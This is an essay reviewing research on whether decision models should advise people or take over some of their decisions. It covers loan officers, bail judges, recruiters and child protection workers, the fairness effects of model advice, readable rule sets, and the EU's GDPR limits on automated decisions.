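When no rule applies, the person's own decision counts as the recommendation. Multiplying by q focuses the search on cases where the person would take the advice. The reconciliation cost, α, is measured in wrong decisions. If α is 0.1, ten disagreements are as bad as one wrong decision, and if α is 1, advice is never worth giving.

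The formula omits the mistakes a person makes after rejecting advice because the rules in this version cannot change them. In the 2024 version, TeamRules also shows how often each rule has been right, which can change these mistakes because people accept confident advice more readily. Wolczynski and colleagues therefore add a term, (1 − q) × (the loss from the person's own decision). They also allow the two kinds of mistake to be weighted differently.

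If both kinds cost the same, the new formula gives a simple test for when to contradict someone. Let v be the probability that the contrary advice is right. Accepting it corrects a mistake with probability v and creates one with probability 1 − v, so the advice is worth giving if

q × (2v − 1) > α.

Suppose v is 0.9 and α is 0.1. If the officer accepts contrary advice half the time, the left side is 0.40 and TeamRules should advise. If the officer is very sure and accepts such advice only 10% of the time, the left side is 0.08 and TeamRules should not advise. A takeover would prevent a net 0.8 mistakes for each of these decisions it changed. A good advising model therefore gives no advice when the officer is wrong but certain, and these may be the cases where a biased officer most needs correcting.

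The search resembles the one for hybrid rule sets, with each change meant to correct a case that adds to the loss. Unlike AuFair's search, it can return a policy with no rules if that is the best one. However, TeamRules needs a true label for every training case, along with the practice decisions and confidence ratings, and its loss contains no measure of fairness.

### What the simulations found

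The first tests used simulated people who were always right on some cases and right about half the time on others. The table gives the percentage of wrong final decisions on loan applicant data when disagreements carried no penalty. Hybrid rule sets, with the person in place of the black box, consider the person's past decisions but not whether the person accepts advice. The rules in the last column ignore the person entirely.

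| When the person accepts advice | Person alone | TeamRules | Hybrid rule sets | Rules that always advise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on their weak cases | 22.9% | 11.1% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
| Mostly on their weak cases | 22.9% | 21.1% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Only on their strong cases | 22.0% | 22.0% | 25.2% | 41.2% |

How people responded to advice mattered more than its quality. People who knew their own weaknesses made about half as many mistakes with TeamRules. For those who accepted advice only where they needed none, TeamRules could do no better than give no advice, and constant advice nearly doubled their mistakes. In the middle row, which the designers consider closest to real experts, the improvement was less than two points.

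The person in the top row follows every recommendation on the weak cases and decides the rest perfectly, so the result is the same as if the model had taken over exactly the weak cases. This suggests that if rules could pick out those cases, a takeover would keep mistakes near 10% whether or not the person would follow advice.

On data about employees leaving their jobs, TeamRules did slightly worse than hybrid rule sets with two of the three kinds of person. The main tests also gave TeamRules perfect information about which advice the person would accept. When it had to learn this from examples, it generally still did better than hybrid rule sets on the loan data, as long as its predictions of acceptance were right at least 60% to 85% of the time, depending on the setting.

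The 2024 study tested more realistic simulated people on data about heart disease, loans and employees. Whether they accepted advice depended on their own confidence and the model's, following patterns from earlier experiments with real people. Wolczynski and colleagues measured the value of advice as the reduction in losses from mistakes minus a penalty for disagreements. A model that was trained only for accuracy and always gave advice caused the greatest losses, sometimes even when it was more accurate than the person. TeamRules either added value or did no harm.

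In one test on the heart disease data, the simulated doctor was right 83% of the time, and the model that always gave advice was right 78% of the time. Its advice made the final decisions worse even when disagreements carried no penalty. TeamRules, built from the same kind of rules, could still help by advising only where the doctor was weak.

Another simulated doctor was right about 90% of men and 60% of women, and was 97.5% confident about everyone. Advice about women had to be accurate and confident enough to change this doctor's mind. A model that was right about 78% of women would raise accuracy for them by 18 points if it took over their cases, but by only 3.6 points if it just advised and the doctor accepted a random fifth of the advice that contradicted the doctor's own judgment. Both TeamRules papers compared advisers with one another and with the person alone, but not with a takeover,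 so that comparison has to rest on arithmetic like this.

### Do real teams beat the better partner?

Most experiments with real people have found that a model that only advises does not do as well as one that decides. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving a model's input. On average, the teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the person or the model alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

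The result depended heavily on which partner was better. When people were more accurate than the model, the team did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the model was more accurate, the team did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the model alone. The second finding matters more for partial takeover, because a lender would want rules to cover the applications on which the model is more accurate than the officer.

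Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the model. They cite an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. In classifying bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the model 73% and the team 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the model 73% and the team 69%. By the formula above, the team did about as well on the reviews as if people had accepted 78% of contrary advice at random.

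Showing people the model's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. Vaccaro and colleagues think results might improve if models did only the parts of a task they are clearly better at. But only three of the experiments divided the work in advance. On average, their results were 0.22 standard deviations better than those of the person or the model alone, whichever was better, with a margin of error that runs from a substantial loss to a large gain. The case against advice is therefore stronger than the direct evidence for dividing the work.

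Agarwal and colleagues (2023) ran experiments with professional radiologists. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), the experiments found that a model's predictions did not make the radiologists' decisions more accurate on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information about the case. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that each case should usually go either to a radiologist or to the model, and seldom to a radiologist with the model's help. Partial takeover also divides cases between people and a model, but it does so to reduce bias, whereas the radiologists' problem was combining two sources of information.

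Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about advice. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that most gave people little chance to learn when to trust the model. A typical study had 30 cases, no practice and no information about which answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions in which people learned the outcomes.

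Teams did worse than the better partner by 0.31 standard deviations when people received explanations without learning the outcomes, and better by 0.30 when they received both, although the margin of error for the second figure includes zero. No study had randomly varied whether people learned the outcomes, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. The finding may also be hard to use in courts and banks. Berger and colleagues note that late or noisy feedback hinders learning. A loan officer waits years to see whether a borrower repays and never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

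Results from medicine are more encouraging but inconclusive. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published up to October 2025, found that most of them reported benefits from human-AI teams. But the studies defined success inconsistently and usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

The person also doesn't have to be the one who combines the two answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and models were more accurate than people or models alone, because they made different errors that cancelled out. This achieves complementarity without requiring anyone to accept a model's advice, but it doesn't save people any time, because people and models both have to judge every case.

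### Do professionals follow advice?

How readily professionals accept advice varies widely. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two equally accurate models that predicted admission on a scale from 1 to 10, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. The two models gave different scores to over 70% of applicants. Seeing the higher score instead of the lower one did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

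This protected applicants from the arbitrary choice of model, but it also suggests that a better score would have changed few decisions. The experiment had no group of officers who decided without scores, so it can't show whether having a score at all made a difference.

Bail judges have responded more strongly to advice. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that a recommendation can change what a judge risks by making a decision, as well as provide information. For instance, a judge might worry less about releasing someone if the official advice was to do so.

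For advice to work well, people must also reject the recommendations that are wrong. The admissions paper reviews other research on whether people do this, and the findings are mixed. Workers who screened reports of child abuse were less likely to follow a score when the system had calculated it wrongly, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. In another study, people who monitored a model were less likely to step in on its least accurate recommendations.

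### What happened when judges overrode a model

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, where bail judges receive a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

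A judge may override the algorithm because they are stricter or more lenient than the people who designed it, so an override isn't necessarily a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many defendants would have missed court or faced a new arrest if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. To estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, they extended the trend across judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone, as Arnold and colleagues did in New York.

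On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 points. Misconduct among released defendants was 15.9%, but it would have been an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. The people the judges detained therefore seem to have been less risky, on average, than those they released.

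Most judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers allowed for other aims the judges might have had, such as preventing violent crime even if more defendants missed court dates. The share was 91% when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and at least 74% in every subgroup they examined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. A more sophisticated algorithm would have done better than 95% of the judges.

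These results show that giving judges the final say reduced accuracy. It's unclear whether the advice helped them, because the study didn't observe the same judges without it. The setting was also unfavourable to human judgement. Judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a video hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant a question. A loan officer who interviews applicants has more chance to learn something that isn't in the model's data.

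There seems to be no comparable study of lenders. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) write that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage, but they cite the study of bail judges, so their claim adds no evidence about lending. Evidence from other professions is mixed. Angelova and colleagues mention research in which managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm hired worse employees. They also mention a study in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more.

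### The judges who override well

About 10% of the judges beat the algorithm, which shows that complementarity is possible even in such hurried hearings. Judges' skill was fairly stable. If a judge's first half of cases predicted a misconduct rate one point above the algorithm's, the rate in the second half averaged about 0.7 points above it.

To find out what made these judges different, the researchers divided all the judges into a high-skill and a low-skill group. The division was rough. A judge counted as low-skill if there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, and as high-skill otherwise. At the same release rates, the high-skill group had 1.5 points less misconduct than the algorithm, and the low-skill group had 3.5 points more.

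The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar files. Experience, sex, political party and a law degree did not predict skill. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, possibly because police work rewards quick decisions.

High-skill and low-skill judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. Low-skill judges were less willing to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither was a strong predictor of risk. They were more willing than high-skill judges to release defendants whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent crime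 while on release.

High-skill judges relied less on money bail and more on conditions such as supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while low-skill judges attached more importance to demographic factors, including race.

A court could try to let only its best judges override the model, but the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably. It also couldn't easily copy their skill by giving the model more data. The researchers added details they had coded from the written reports to their predictions of the judges' decisions, but these details explained little of the difference between the groups, so most of what the best judges noticed was still missing from the data.

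## Do people working with models decide more fairly?

People advised by a model usually make more mistakes than a good model would make alone. An organisation that wants to reduce bias might accept the extra mistakes if the advice led its people to treat groups more equally.

A short calculation gives a starting point. Take one group's deserving members, and let p be the person's approval rate for them and m the model's. If the person accepts a random share g of the advice that contradicts their decisions, the group's true positive rate becomes

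(1 − g) × p + g × m.

If a person accepts the same share g of the model's contrary advice for both groups, the final gap is a weighted average of the person's gap and the model's, with weight g on the model's. Suppose an officer approves 80% of qualified men and 60% of qualified women, and a model would approve 85% of each. If the officer accepts half of the model's contrary advice, the gap narrows from 20 points to 10. Letting the model decide all these cases would close it.

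But people may not accept advice equally often for both groups. If the officer accepts 80% of the contrary advice about men and 20% of the contrary advice about women, the approval rates are 84% and 65%, and the gap is still 19 points. If the officer accepts none of the contrary advice about women, the gap widens to 24 points, even though the model treats both groups alike.

### Hiding sex from the model

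*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) showed that leaving sex or race out of a model can make decisions less fair when the model only advises a person. Developers often leave them out to try to make a model fair.

In their theory, a decision-maker estimates a quantity for each person. For a loan officer, this could be a repayment score from 0 to 100. The officer has beliefs about the average score of men with a certain kind of file and the average score of women with the same kind of file. The model supplies the average score of past borrowers with that kind of file. The officer combines these beliefs with the model's average in the statistically correct way. The officer's only error is believing that men and women differ more than they do.

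Let δ be the difference the officer believes in and Δ the true difference. Let σ² be the variance of individual scores around their group's average, τ² the variance that expresses the officer's uncertainty about each average, and n the number of past borrowers, half of them women. If the model gives one average for everybody, the officer's estimates for men and women still differ by δ. If it gives a separate average for each sex, they differ on average by

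(σ² × δ + (n/2) × τ² × Δ) / (σ² + (n/2) × τ²).

This is a weighted average of the officer's belief and the truth, and more data brings it closer to the truth.

Suppose σ is 20, τ is 5 and n is 96. The officer then gives the original belief a weight of 400 and the data a weight of 1,200, three times as much. The table shows the estimates for men and women with identical files.

| | Men | Women | Difference |
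|---|---|---|---|
| True average | 72 | 70 | 2 |
| Officer alone | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Model without sex, deciding alone | 71 | 71 | 0 |
| Model with sex, deciding alone | 72 | 70 | 2 |
| Officer advised by the model without sex | 74.5 | 64.5 | 10 |
| Officer advised by the model with sex | 71.5 | 67.5 | 4 |

The officer can tell from an overall average of 71 that these applicants are better than expected, but not that the women are nearly as good as the men. The officer therefore raises both estimates by 4.5 points. If the officer approves anyone with an estimated score of at least 66, the men still get loans and the women still don't. At the same cutoff, both groups get loans if the officer sees a separate average for each.

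When a model decides alone, leaving out sex means that men and women with the same file are treated the same, though the decisions are usually less accurate. When the model only advises an officer, leaving out sex can make the officer's decisions both less equal and less accurate. In the table, it raises the error in the officer's estimate for women from 2.5 points to 5.5. Gillis and colleagues proved that both effects also hold for a wide range of other beliefs the officer might have, once there is enough data, unless the officer is too certain for any data to matter.

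The result applies to mistaken beliefs. An officer who knows that women repay but prefers not to lend to them would not change after seeing better averages. The theory also compares people with the same file, whatever their true labels, so it doesn't directly predict the true positive rate gap. Still, it identifies an advantage of takeover, which is that the officer's beliefs about women don't affect decisions on the cases a rule covers.

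Gillis and colleagues tested the idea in an experiment and call their results preliminary. They asked 1,241 people to guess how well others had done on a short mathematics test, and collected 14,248 guesses. Participants always saw the test-taker's sex, age and education. They also saw the average score of a group of earlier test-takers, either men and women together or only people of the same sex as the person they were judging.

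Women had done better than men on average, but participants who saw combined averages guessed the opposite. Those who saw separate averages rated the two sexes about equally. This result fits the theory, but the reason was different. When men and women had similar ages and education, participants with combined averages already rated them about equally. Separate averages led participants to rate the women higher, which was more accurate but increased the difference between the sexes. The original error came mostly from misunderstanding how education relates to test scores for each sex, not from a low opinion of women with the same profile as men.

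### Advice trained to correct the person

A designer could also build the advice around the person's bias. Ravishankar, Shah and Neill (2025), in *Learning Representational Disparities*, propose a small neural network that imitates the person's decisions and also learns a correction to them. The correction should reduce the difference in what later happens to the two groups, and be simple enough to explain to the person. Training minimises

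0.99 × (difference in outcomes) + 0.01 × (size of the correction) + 1,000 × (error in imitating the person) + 1,000 × (error in predicting outcomes).

The large weights keep the imitation accurate, so that the correction describes how this particular person would have to change.

The method accounts for outcomes because equal decisions don't always lead to equal results. Suppose a housing agency gives vouchers to two groups at the same rate, but landlords turn away one group's voucher holders more often. The correction would then recommend more vouchers for that group. AuFair, by contrast, accounts only for the decisions.

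Ravishankar and colleagues tested the method on three public data sets with invented outcomes. In one test on the Adult data, both the decisions and the later outcomes disadvantaged women. The method left a 7-point gap in outcomes between women and men, compared with 12 points for an earlier method that only made the decisions independent of sex.

Nobody has tested whether people would follow such advice. On the Adult dataset, the correction depended most on whether someone was a husband. In one example, it narrowed the gap between men and women by levelling down, lowering husbands' chances of a good outcome. A loan officer might well ignore advice to be stricter with husbands. The method is also designed to equalise rates of good outcomes, so it doesn't necessarily reduce the gap in true positive rates.

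### Child protection workers with a risk score

The most encouraging field evidence comes from a county in Colorado, where child protection teams decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial there with 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. For about half of the households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use race. Teams were free to ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available.

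Teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they had the score, but they seem to have chosen better when they had it. Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). They also did 0.05 standard deviations better on an index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect (p = 0.046).

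Without the score, the index was worse for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls than for other children. With it, these differences were 50% to 80% smaller, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Grimon and Mills explain that a software error made the combined result look highly significant in earlier versions of the paper.

The score also seems to have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black families. Among children with below-median scores, teams without access to the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others. Teams with access investigated both groups at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

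The law and practical constraints ruled out a third group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the algorithm would have done alone, and concluded that workers with the score probably did better, both at protecting children and at treating groups equally. This estimate is weaker evidence than the trial itself, because the algorithm never actually made the decisions.

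### Recruiters with suggested candidates

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compares recruiters, a model and the two combined. It analyses 58,765 job openings that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each opening, the model suggested 100 candidates. The recruiter could look at the suggestions before searching the database or skip them.

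Kaya and Bogers divided the share of available women that recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a lower ratio means women were less likely to hear about a job.

| How the candidates were chosen | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| By recruiters who skipped the suggestions | 0.813 |
| By the model alone, if the platform had contacted its top suggestions | 0.699 |
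| By recruiters who looked at the suggestions | 0.854 |
| Of these, candidates from the suggestions | 0.791 |
| Of these, candidates from later searches | 0.876 |

Recruiters chose lists that were more balanced between men and women than the model's, and recruiters who used both methods had the most balanced lists. The platform hid candidates' names, photographs and sex, so the recruiters did not achieve this by seeing who was a woman, although a CV can contain other hints. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the model learned its bias from a period when recruiters still saw names and photographs. Balance did not seem to make the lists worse, since candidates on more balanced lists replied positively slightly more often.

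The result for recruiters working with the model is less certain than the model's own poor result. Recruiters chose when to look at the suggestions, so the jobs where they looked may have differed from the jobs where they didn't. The model's own suggestions had a ratio of 0.710 on jobs where recruiters looked at them and 0.699 across all jobs, so the ratio on the skipped jobs must have been roughly 0.68. That difference of 0.03 is most of the 0.041 by which recruiters with suggestions did better than those without. Looking at the suggestions may therefore have helped little or not at all. (The paper's text gives the 0.041 improvement as 0.063, which is the difference between the later searches and the recruiters who skipped the suggestions.)

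The ratio also counts every available candidate, whether or not they suited the job, so it measures demographic parity. A ratio below 1 could partly reflect differences in the jobs that men and women are qualified for.

### Judges with risk scores

In the courts, advice from risk tools seems to have changed racial disparities very little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a review of 21 articles that found little evidence that the tools had affected racial and ethnic groups differently, but it also found few high-quality studies. Weak studies can easily miss an effect, so the review doesn't prove that the tools are harmless.

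The first randomised field trial covered 1,891 cases. Decisions agreed with the tool's recommendation about 70% of the time, but showing the recommendation did not significantly change how often decisions were wrong about reoffending. The same was true for each race and sex separately. According to Grimon and Mills, the trial evaluated only one judge, so other judges might respond differently.

Evidence from Virginia suggests that people can apply advice unequally. Judges there received recommendations on which offenders could avoid prison, and often departed from them. Departures linked to race led to longer sentences for Black offenders, while those linked to age, marital status or employment were more lenient. The judges may have had unrecorded reasons, but the pattern resembles that of the loan officer who accepts favourable advice about men more readily than about women.

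Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe a laboratory experiment in which risk scores made people's predictions more accurate. With the scores, participants wrongly predicted reoffending less often for both Black and white defendants, but for high-risk defendants the scores affected the two groups differently.

### Two accurate models with opposite effects

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) measured the true positive rate gap directly in a laboratory study of hiring, *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*. They showed people on a crowdsourcing site eight short biographies at a time and asked them to pick the four that belonged to a certain occupation. Each occupation had equal numbers of men and women. The study collected 38,400 judgements, some from people working alone and others from people who also saw recommendations.

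The recommendations came from a neural network, a simpler model based on word counts, or chance. The display was identical in each case, and participants didn't know which source was used. The table gives women's true positive rate minus men's, in percentage points.

| Occupation | People alone | Neural network alone | People with neural network | Word-count model alone | People with word-count model | People with random advice |
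|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | −2 | −4 | −3 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Paralegal | +9 | +11 | +3 | +23 | +15 | +7 |
| Physician | −2 | +9 | 0 | +5 | +6 | 0 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −7 | −3 | −16 | −16 | −13 |
| Professor | +2 | −4 | −3 | −6 | −3 | 0 |
| Teacher | +10 | +3 | +2 | +4 | +7 | +3 |

Regardless of direction, the gap averaged 5 points for people alone, 2 with the neural network's advice and 8 with the word-count model's. Both models made people more accurate. People alone found between 52% and 61% of the right candidates, depending on the occupation. They found 61% to 70% with the neural network and 66% to 75% with the word-count model. An employer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen the word-count model and increased the bias.

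When the word-count model was wrong, people followed it in 70% to 81% of cases, compared with 50% to 66% for the neural network. Peng and colleagues suggest that a simpler model's answers make more intuitive sense to people. That is a guess, since participants saw no explanations, but people may also fail to catch the mistakes of an adviser built from readable rules if those mistakes look plausible.

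The smaller differences in the table mean little, because each gap comes from about 400 men and 400 women and has a standard error of roughly 3.5 points. Random advice reduced the gap for teachers from 10 points to 3, almost as much as the neural network did. Anyone who partly follows random advice will treat the two sexes more equally, because the advice has no bias. But random advice increased the gap for surgeons. Its lack of bias can't explain that increase, which may be due to chance.

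Both models were much more accurate alone than people were with their advice, and found at least 78% of the right candidates in every occupation. Letting the neural network decide would therefore have reduced mistakes further, but on these figures it would also have been less fair, because its average gap was 6 points, compared with 2 for people who had its advice.

### Telling people that the model may be biased

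Another idea is to warn people about the adviser's bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans without legal training to grant or deny parole in cases based on real criminal records. The researchers assigned the same criminal histories to Black and white candidates of both sexes, so the records favoured no group.

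Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with recommendations and a chart of the model's supposed racial bias. The order of the three conditions varied. The researchers invented the recommendations and charts instead of using a real model, and balanced the recommendations so that they gave no useful information about who would reoffend.

For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the absolute difference in accuracy between decisions about Black and white candidates. This difference averaged 27 points without advice, 17 with recommendations, and 11 with both recommendations and charts. They concluded that the charts made decisions fairer.

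A simpler explanation is that the number of decisions differed between conditions. In the first condition, each participant judged only four Black and four white candidates. An unbiased person who was right 60% of the time, the participants' average, would often get three right in one group and two in the other, a difference of 25 percentage points. The table compares the results with what chance would produce for such a person.

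| Condition | Decisions per racial group | Average difference found | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 27 points | 27 points |
| With recommendations | 8 | 17 points | 19 points |
| With recommendations and charts | 16 | 11 points | 14 points |

In every condition, the difference is no larger than expected from chance. It fell by 16 points, and chance accounts for about 13 of them. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Keeping the sign of each difference would have made a better test, because chance errors would then have cancelled out across participants. The experiment gives little reason to think the charts worked, though it doesn't show that they failed.

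### Why did some teams do better than others?

The answer depends partly on whether the person or the model is more biased. In Denmark, the model was more biased than the recruiters, so letting it take over would have increased bias. Advice was safer because recruiters could reject the model's suggestions. When the person is more biased, advice leaves part of that bias in place, while a takeover removes it from the cases the model decides. An organisation therefore needs to measure the bias of both on the same cases before it gives the model any decisions.

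Advice is especially useful when the person and the model are biased in opposite directions. If a person's gap is 10 points against women and a model's is 10 points against men, accepting half of the model's contrary advice brings the gap to zero, whereas letting either decide alone leaves a gap of 10 points. Something similar may have happened in Colorado. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers prevented the excessive investigations of Hispanic and low-income families that an algorithm alone would have caused, and that the algorithm's score helped workers investigate fewer low-risk Black children. A partial takeover could use the same differences by giving the model only the cases it decides more fairly than people do, if a rule can describe those cases.

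The Colorado workers also had relevant information that the score didn't include, because they heard the current allegation while the score relied on the family's history. By law, they had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no record, and could not investigate a family with a long record if the new report did not describe abuse or neglect. Their notes suggest that the score helped them focus on factors the algorithm didn't include, such as a change in the family's circumstances. The benefits came mostly in the more complex cases.

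As a result, the score helped even though workers didn't simply follow it. They were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children when they could see the scores than when they couldn't. Grimon and Mills also considered making investigation compulsory above a certain score, a partial takeover by a single rule. They estimate that the workers' own choices, made with the score available, were probably better. That is the most direct evidence here against taking decisions away from people, but it concerns a rule that ignores the most important fact in the case. The bail judges who did worse than an algorithm had only hurried hearings, and the participants in the hiring study had only the same text as the models, so a takeover in those settings would have lost much less information.

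Discussion may also have helped. The Colorado workers met in teams of about five, wrote down their reasons and had to agree, and the score increased equality more in larger teams. The county did not assign workers to teams at random, so larger teams may have differed in other ways. In Denmark, too, the candidates recruiters contacted were more balanced than those they only viewed, even when recruiters skipped the suggestions (0.813 against 0.687), perhaps because they gave the final choice more thought.

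Loan officers usually decide alone, and having five people discuss every application would cost a bank far more. The bank could afford to have a few applications discussed if rules decided the routine ones, but nobody has tested that arrangement. These studies also didn't compare advice with a partial takeover on the same kinds of cases. A bank could do so by applying its rules automatically for some randomly chosen officers and showing the same rules to others as advice. It would then need true labels for a random sample of both groups' applications, including refused ones, to find out which arrangement turned away fewer deserving women.

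## Who can check the rules, and may they lawfully decide?

Before trying out any rules, even on a few officers, the bank would need people to check them. The three rules that Wang and Saar-Tsechansky published for the Adult data show what they might find. The first rule predicts a high income for certain people with at least 10 years of education, but only if "relationship = Wife". Anyone can see that this condition stands in for sex. A husband with the same education doesn't meet it, so unless another rule covers him, his case goes to the original decision-maker.

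Anyone who reads the rule can see that it favours wives. A neural network could favour them in the same way without anyone noticing, because the preference would be hidden among thousands of numbers. An engineer could find it by changing "husband" to "wife" in some files and comparing the results, but would first have to suspect that the word mattered.

Reading a rule shows its conditions but not its effects. The third rule predicts a low income for divorced people whose highest level of education is high school. It doesn't mention sex, and nobody can tell by reading it whether it covers more women than men or how often it is wrong. Finding out requires data that includes true labels.

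Readable rules also leave most decisions unexplained. In the Adult dataset, the two positive rules decide at most about 6% of cases, because so few people are wives or have a doctorate. The negative rule decides some more, and the original decision-maker decides the rest. If an officer refused a loan applicant, the applicant would learn from the rules only that none of them applied.

### The argument for readable models

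Wang and Saar-Tsechansky cite *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019), to support their demand for readable rules. Rudin objected to training a black box and then building a simpler model to explain it. The explanation can't match the black box in every case, since otherwise the organisation could use the explanation and discard the black box. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong about the other 10%, and a refused applicant can't tell whether their case is among them.

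Rudin also argued that a black box is often no more accurate than a readable model when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or the number of past arrests. Many models tend to fit such data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple.

The point about explanations applies strongly to partial takeover, because a rule that decides a case is also the full explanation of the decision. An officer's reasoning can't be inspected, and the reason the officer gives for a refusal is added afterwards and may not be what led to it.

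The point about accuracy has more exceptions. Wang's hybrid rule sets could make most decisions on some datasets without losing accuracy, but only a small share on others. Photographs and scans contain few facts that could go in a short rule. Publishing rules also lets applicants adjust their files to fit them, which matters little when a rule depends on having a doctorate but more when it depends on something a bank can't easily verify.

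It is also unclear what makes a model readable, and for whom. A regulator asking why one person didn't get a loan needs something different from an engineer looking for faults. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue that researchers should judge readability by what people manage to do with a model, not by whether it looks simple to its designer.

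### Do people notice a readable model's mistakes?

They tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see how much weight it gave each fact, while others saw only its predictions. All versions made almost identical predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

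Participants who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants followed those of the eight-fact model with hidden weights. Both groups would have made more accurate estimates if they had followed their model more closely.

The most worrying result was that participants who could see the model's weights corrected a large error less than those who couldn't. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its prediction for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. The result was the same in a second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth to resemble those in the rest of the country.

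Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from noticing that the apartment was unusual. Two changes seemed to help. When participants estimated every price before they knew there was a model, those who later saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

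These participants were members of the public judging one prediction at a time, and they saw weights instead of rules. A bank's reviewers would know more and could take longer. But a short rule has the same weakness as the weight for bathrooms, because it takes no account of anything it leaves out. If a rule approves women who have a degree and a career break, it also approves a woman who has both and debts she can't repay. Nobody sees her application once the model has taken over the decision, so the reviewers have to anticipate cases like hers when they check the rule.

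The bank could adopt both changes. Reviewers could first decide a sample of covered applications without seeing the rules, and then look at the most unusual applications each rule covers.

### May a rule decide a case that nobody reviews?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions, including explicit consent and necessity for a contract. EU or national law can also authorise such decisions. The right applies to each decision separately, so refusing an application by rule, without human review, falls under the ban even if an officer decides every other application.

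The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 22 broadly in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay, and lenders use the result. The agency argued that the lenders made the decisions, but the Court held that calculating the probability is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If a score sent to a bank employee can count as an automated decision, a rule that refuses people without involving an employee certainly can.

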